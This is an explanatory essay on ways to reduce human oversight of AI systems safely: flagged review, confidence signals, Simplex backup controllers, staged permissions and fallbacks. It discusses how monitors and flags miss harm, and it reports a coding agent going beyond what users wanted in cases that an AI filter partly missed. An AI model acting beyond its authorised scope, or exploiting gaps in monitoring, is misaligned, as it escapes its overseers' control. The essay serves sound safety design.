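Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful, and software flags 100 actions, including 18 of the 20 harmful ones. At three minutes per review, checking only the flagged actions cuts the daily work from 50 hours to five, but two harmful actions get through even if reviewers recognise every harmful action they see.

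Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a failure costs. If each review costs $3, the daily totals are:

| Cost of one harmful action | Reviewing all 1,000 | Reviewing the flagged 100 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $3,000 | $500 |
| $1,350 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| $10,000 | $3,000 | $20,300 |
| $1 million | $3,000 | About $2 million |

The two approaches cost the same when a failure costs 450 times as much as a review. Above that ratio, reviewing everything is cheaper. In practice, some actions can do far more damage than others, so a company should send the most dangerous types of action to a person for review, whatever their score.

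Real reviewers also miss some harmful actions. If people check all 1,000 actions a day and catch only 80% of the harmful ones, they miss four. They may pay more attention if they review only flagged actions, because 18% of those are harmful, compared with 2% of all actions. If they catch 95% of the harmful actions that are flagged, about three a day get through, including those that were never flagged. Selective review would then be safer and take a tenth of the work.

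Some evidence suggests that people stop reading approval requests carefully. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent accept 93% of them, though this doesn't prove that users miss much, because most requests may be harmless. Anthropic built a filter in which another AI model reviews actions instead of the user. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A stricter first stage missed 6.6% of those cases but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions.

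The miss rates are rough because there were so few harmful cases, and they come from software work. They still suggest that it is fairly optimistic to assume a flag catches 90% of harmful actions.

The company also needs to find out which harmful actions its flag misses. In the example, reviewing a random 45 of the 900 unflagged actions each day would catch one harmful action about every ten days. This is slow, but without such checks the company would learn about missed actions only from the damage they cause.

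### Whether an AI's confidence predicts failure

The simplest flag is the AI's own confidence. It is useful if the AI tends to be less confident when it is about to fail. Ideally this confidence is also *calibrated*, so that the AI succeeds about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%.

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) was the first study of calibration in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It found that the models' confidence figures were often wrong. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested whether such a model's confidence could at least separate failures from successes, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen failed run had lower confidence than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would score 0.5.

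The original model scored 0.45, no better than guessing. After training on examples of success and failure, it scored 0.74. The training also changed how the robot moved, and its success rate fell from 58% to 55% over 100 simulated test cases. Godwin used OpenVLA, a model from 2024, so newer models may score higher before this training.

Signals inside the model can be more informative than the confidence it reports. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely a robot's internal state resembled those in successful demonstrations. On a newer model, this measure scored 0.88 in simulation.

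Huang and colleagues then tested whether the signal could identify the runs where help was needed. In 300 simulated runs, the robot succeeded 88.7% of the time on its own. When an expert briefly took over in the 10% of runs with the lowest confidence, success rose to 94.7%, cutting failures by about half. Help in a randomly chosen 9% of runs raised success only to 89.7%.

That result is probably optimistic for real supervision. The expert was another program, so it didn't get tired or need time to understand the situation. The researchers also chose which runs to help after watching each unassisted run to its end, though without knowing whether it had succeeded. In 151 runs on a real robot arm, predicted and actual success rates differed by about 10 percentage points on average. The gap was largest for folding towels, at 16 points, and the robot failed half of those runs.

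#### A rule for when to request help

A robot also needs a threshold for requesting help. *Conformal prediction* sets one from past examples with known answers. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, used 80 such examples and aimed to include the right answer at least 85% of the time. For each example, they took the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option in the task and subtracted it from 1. They then took the 69th smallest of the 80 results, since 0.85 × 81 rounds up to 69.

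If that shortfall were 0.7, the robot would keep every option with a probability of at least 0.3. What happens next depends on which options remain:

- **One action.** The robot carries it out.
- **Several options.** The robot requests clarification, such as which of two bins to use.
- **Only "none of the above".** A person guides the robot by remote control, and it learns from the correction.

In a test with a real robot arm moving a cup, people had to intervene for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot requested help whenever several versions of its model disagreed. In a harder task, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%, respectively. These percentages exclude the time people spent watching, so the saving over constant supervision was larger than it appears. But they also count each clarification as only one step.

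The 85% is an average over cases like those in the calibration set, so it is a poor guide to situations the examples don't cover, where a person may be needed most. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the guarantee's assumption is less plausible over a sequence of steps, because each action changes what the robot faces next. Yuan and colleagues calibrated on whole sequences to reduce this problem.

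### A simple controller that takes over

Some dangers develop too fast for the AI to ask a human for help. In these cases, engineers can pair the AI with a simple controller whose behaviour they can verify, and add a monitor that switches between the two. *GURU* (2026) credits this design, the Simplex architecture, to Sha's work in 2001 and describes its later use in aircraft and spacecraft.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built one for a pole that a motor has to keep balanced upright. The monitor combines the angles and speeds of the pole and its supporting arm into an instability index:

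*V* = *x*ᵀ*Px*

Here *x* lists the four measurements. The researchers chose the matrix *P* so that the simple controller should be able to recover from any state in which *V* is below 1. *V* is 0 when the pole is upright and still.

A neural network normally controls the motor, and the monitor runs every two milliseconds. If *V* reaches 1, the simple controller takes over. It hands back control only when *V* falls below 0.1, because a single threshold could make the system switch back and forth rapidly. In a test on the real pole, someone pushed it hard and the network drove it towards instability. The simple controller steadied it, and the network then resumed control.

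Nobody has to watch such a system with a hand on the switch, but someone should still find out why the backup took over. The design can fail in several ways:

- **The monitor may switch too late.** The safe region is an estimate, and it might include states from which the simple controller can't recover. Nesti and colleagues found none when they checked its edge in simulation, but such a check can't rule them out. One bad command could also push the machine too far between checks.
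- **It may switch too often.** A cautious estimate of the safe region leaves the AI little room to work. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, give a mobile robot several backup controllers and adjust the region to the situation. The robot stayed safe when they introduced faults.
- **A bad sensor can mislead both controllers.** In Nesti and colleagues' design, the network and the backup use the same measurements of the pole.

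A backup controller also works only if engineers can define the danger it must prevent. A monitor can measure a pole's angle or a rover's distance from a wall. The Waymo car in Austin could not have used a simple measurement to determine whether the school bus was still loading children.

### Permissions that grow with the record

A company can start by requiring human approval for every action an AI proposes, then let the AI carry out low-risk actions alone, and later riskier ones. At each stage, the company drops the approval requirement for the actions with the best records. The chemical plant in Yokkaichi did something similar when it extended its AI's control of a column from 35 days to almost a year before adopting the AI.

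*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) recommends introducing AI to grid control rooms step by step, so operators have time to learn and build trust. Al-Refai and colleagues propose a framework that, like the graded certification of aircraft and cars, requires more evidence for more dangerous functions.

The record has to include the harmful proposals that reviewers blocked, because accident figures leave them out. It must also be long, because by the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 harmless proposals in a row rule out only a harmful rate above 0.1%. At 1,000 actions a day, that could still mean an average of one harmful action a day. Permissions should narrow again after a major software update or a move to new conditions.

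People often widen permissions without such a record. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of its coding agent, new users let the agent work without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience, according to The Decoder. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

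Experienced users had therefore moved from approving actions to monitoring them. Their more frequent interruptions suggest they were still paying attention, but don't show whether they caught as many mistakes as they would have by approving each action. They may also have been giving the agent harder tasks. Staged permissions in a power station would need more formal tests, because operators can't undo physical damage the way programmers can often undo a change to code.

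### Waiting safely for an answer

A company needs fewer people on standby for rare emergencies if its machines can enter a safe fallback state on their own. A machine does this after a trigger such as a lost connection, an unanswered request or conditions outside those it was approved for. Staff then have minutes instead of seconds to respond.

People can help design a warning once instead of watching every run. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) built one from a handful of runs that a person watched, stopping any that looked unsafe. The warning should catch a chosen share of future errors, and on a real quadcopter it switched on a backup safety mode. But it imitates one person's judgement, so it may miss dangers that the person didn't recognise.

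A fallback can also be wrong for the situation. Pulling over is usually safe for a car, but a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath. A car with several fallbacks could choose a better one, but only if its sensors and software correctly identified what had happened in the crash.

Some systems, such as power grids, can't simply stop, because they have to keep supplying customers while they recover. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes monitoring and fallback as part of a grid's design. The fallback might be a simpler way of operating, with more spare capacity, and operators would have to prepare it in advance.

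### When hundreds of machines fall back together

Engineers can test a fallback on one machine and still miss what happens when a whole fleet uses it. Suppose 3,000 cars each stop for ten minutes once every 100 hours. On average, five would be stopped at any moment, which a city would hardly notice, but a shared fault could stop all 3,000 at once. This happened on a smaller scale during the San Francisco blackout. In Spain and Portugal, power plants that disconnected to protect themselves pushed the voltage even higher for the rest.

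Adding more copies of the same software doesn't help because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, the copies can share the same design faults. According to *GURU*, the main concern of this kind in nuclear plants is software faults common to every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. Using different designs is expensive for a fleet, because the company would have to test two versions, each with only part of the operating record.

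Another option is to stagger the fallbacks. If 100,000 homes each export 5 kilowatts of solar power and all stop exporting when a control server fails, the grid loses 500 megawatts at once. If each home waits a random time of up to 30 minutes before stopping, the grid loses about 17 megawatts a minute, which gives operators time to replace it. But if the homes are stopping because a local line is overloaded, the same delay could damage the line. Engineers therefore need to simulate a fallback both on a single machine and across the group, because it has to suit both.

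### Fewer interventions and harder cases

All five methods reduce how often people take part, so the skills they need in an emergency can fade. The cases that still reach them also tend to be harder.

How much practice people lose depends on the method. A person who reviews flagged actions still practises on difficult cases, but sees few ordinary ones and may lose their sense of what is normal. A backup controller removes both kinds of practice, because it handles the emergency before anyone can.

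Sharma and Pursiainen call for substantial investment in simulations, exercises and operator experience. Random checks of unflagged actions would also help, because they would show reviewers ordinary cases and measure what the flag misses. In the earlier example, checking 45 such actions a day would take a little over two of the 45 hours that selective review saves.

### Whether a good record should end human approval

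Requiring human approval delays every action, and reviewers who see mostly harmless requests may stop reading them. Both problems are arguments for relaxing the requirement as a machine's record improves. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's researchers object to rules that prescribe how people must interact with an agent, such as by approving every action. Anthropic sells such an agent, so it has an interest in opposing these rules, but research on complacency supports the concern that reviewers stop paying attention. If a machine with a long record makes fewer mistakes than the person checking it, keeping the approval step may even cause harm.

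Sharma and Pursiainen accept more autonomy where people can monitor a system, interrupt it and take control in time, but they would keep human authority over high-consequence and strategic decisions. A system's good record would not resolve their concerns about unfamiliar crises and the need for someone to be accountable.

The two sides' views overlap. Sharma and Pursiainen don't want a person to approve every routine action, and Anthropic says its filter does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. They mainly disagree about whether a very good record should eventually end the requirement for human approval of even the most dangerous actions.

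There is a strong case for relaxing approval requirements for frequent actions that are easy to reverse, because evidence builds up quickly and mistakes do little harm. For rare and dangerous actions, the record will usually be too short to show that approval is unnecessary. Keeping approval is also a small burden if the action can wait. If ten of a system's 1,000 daily actions could cause serious damage, reviewing each for ten minutes would take less than two hours a day. Dangerous actions that can't wait are harder to supervise, because approval that comes too late provides no protection. People can control those actions only beforehand, by setting the limits and deciding whether to use the system at all.
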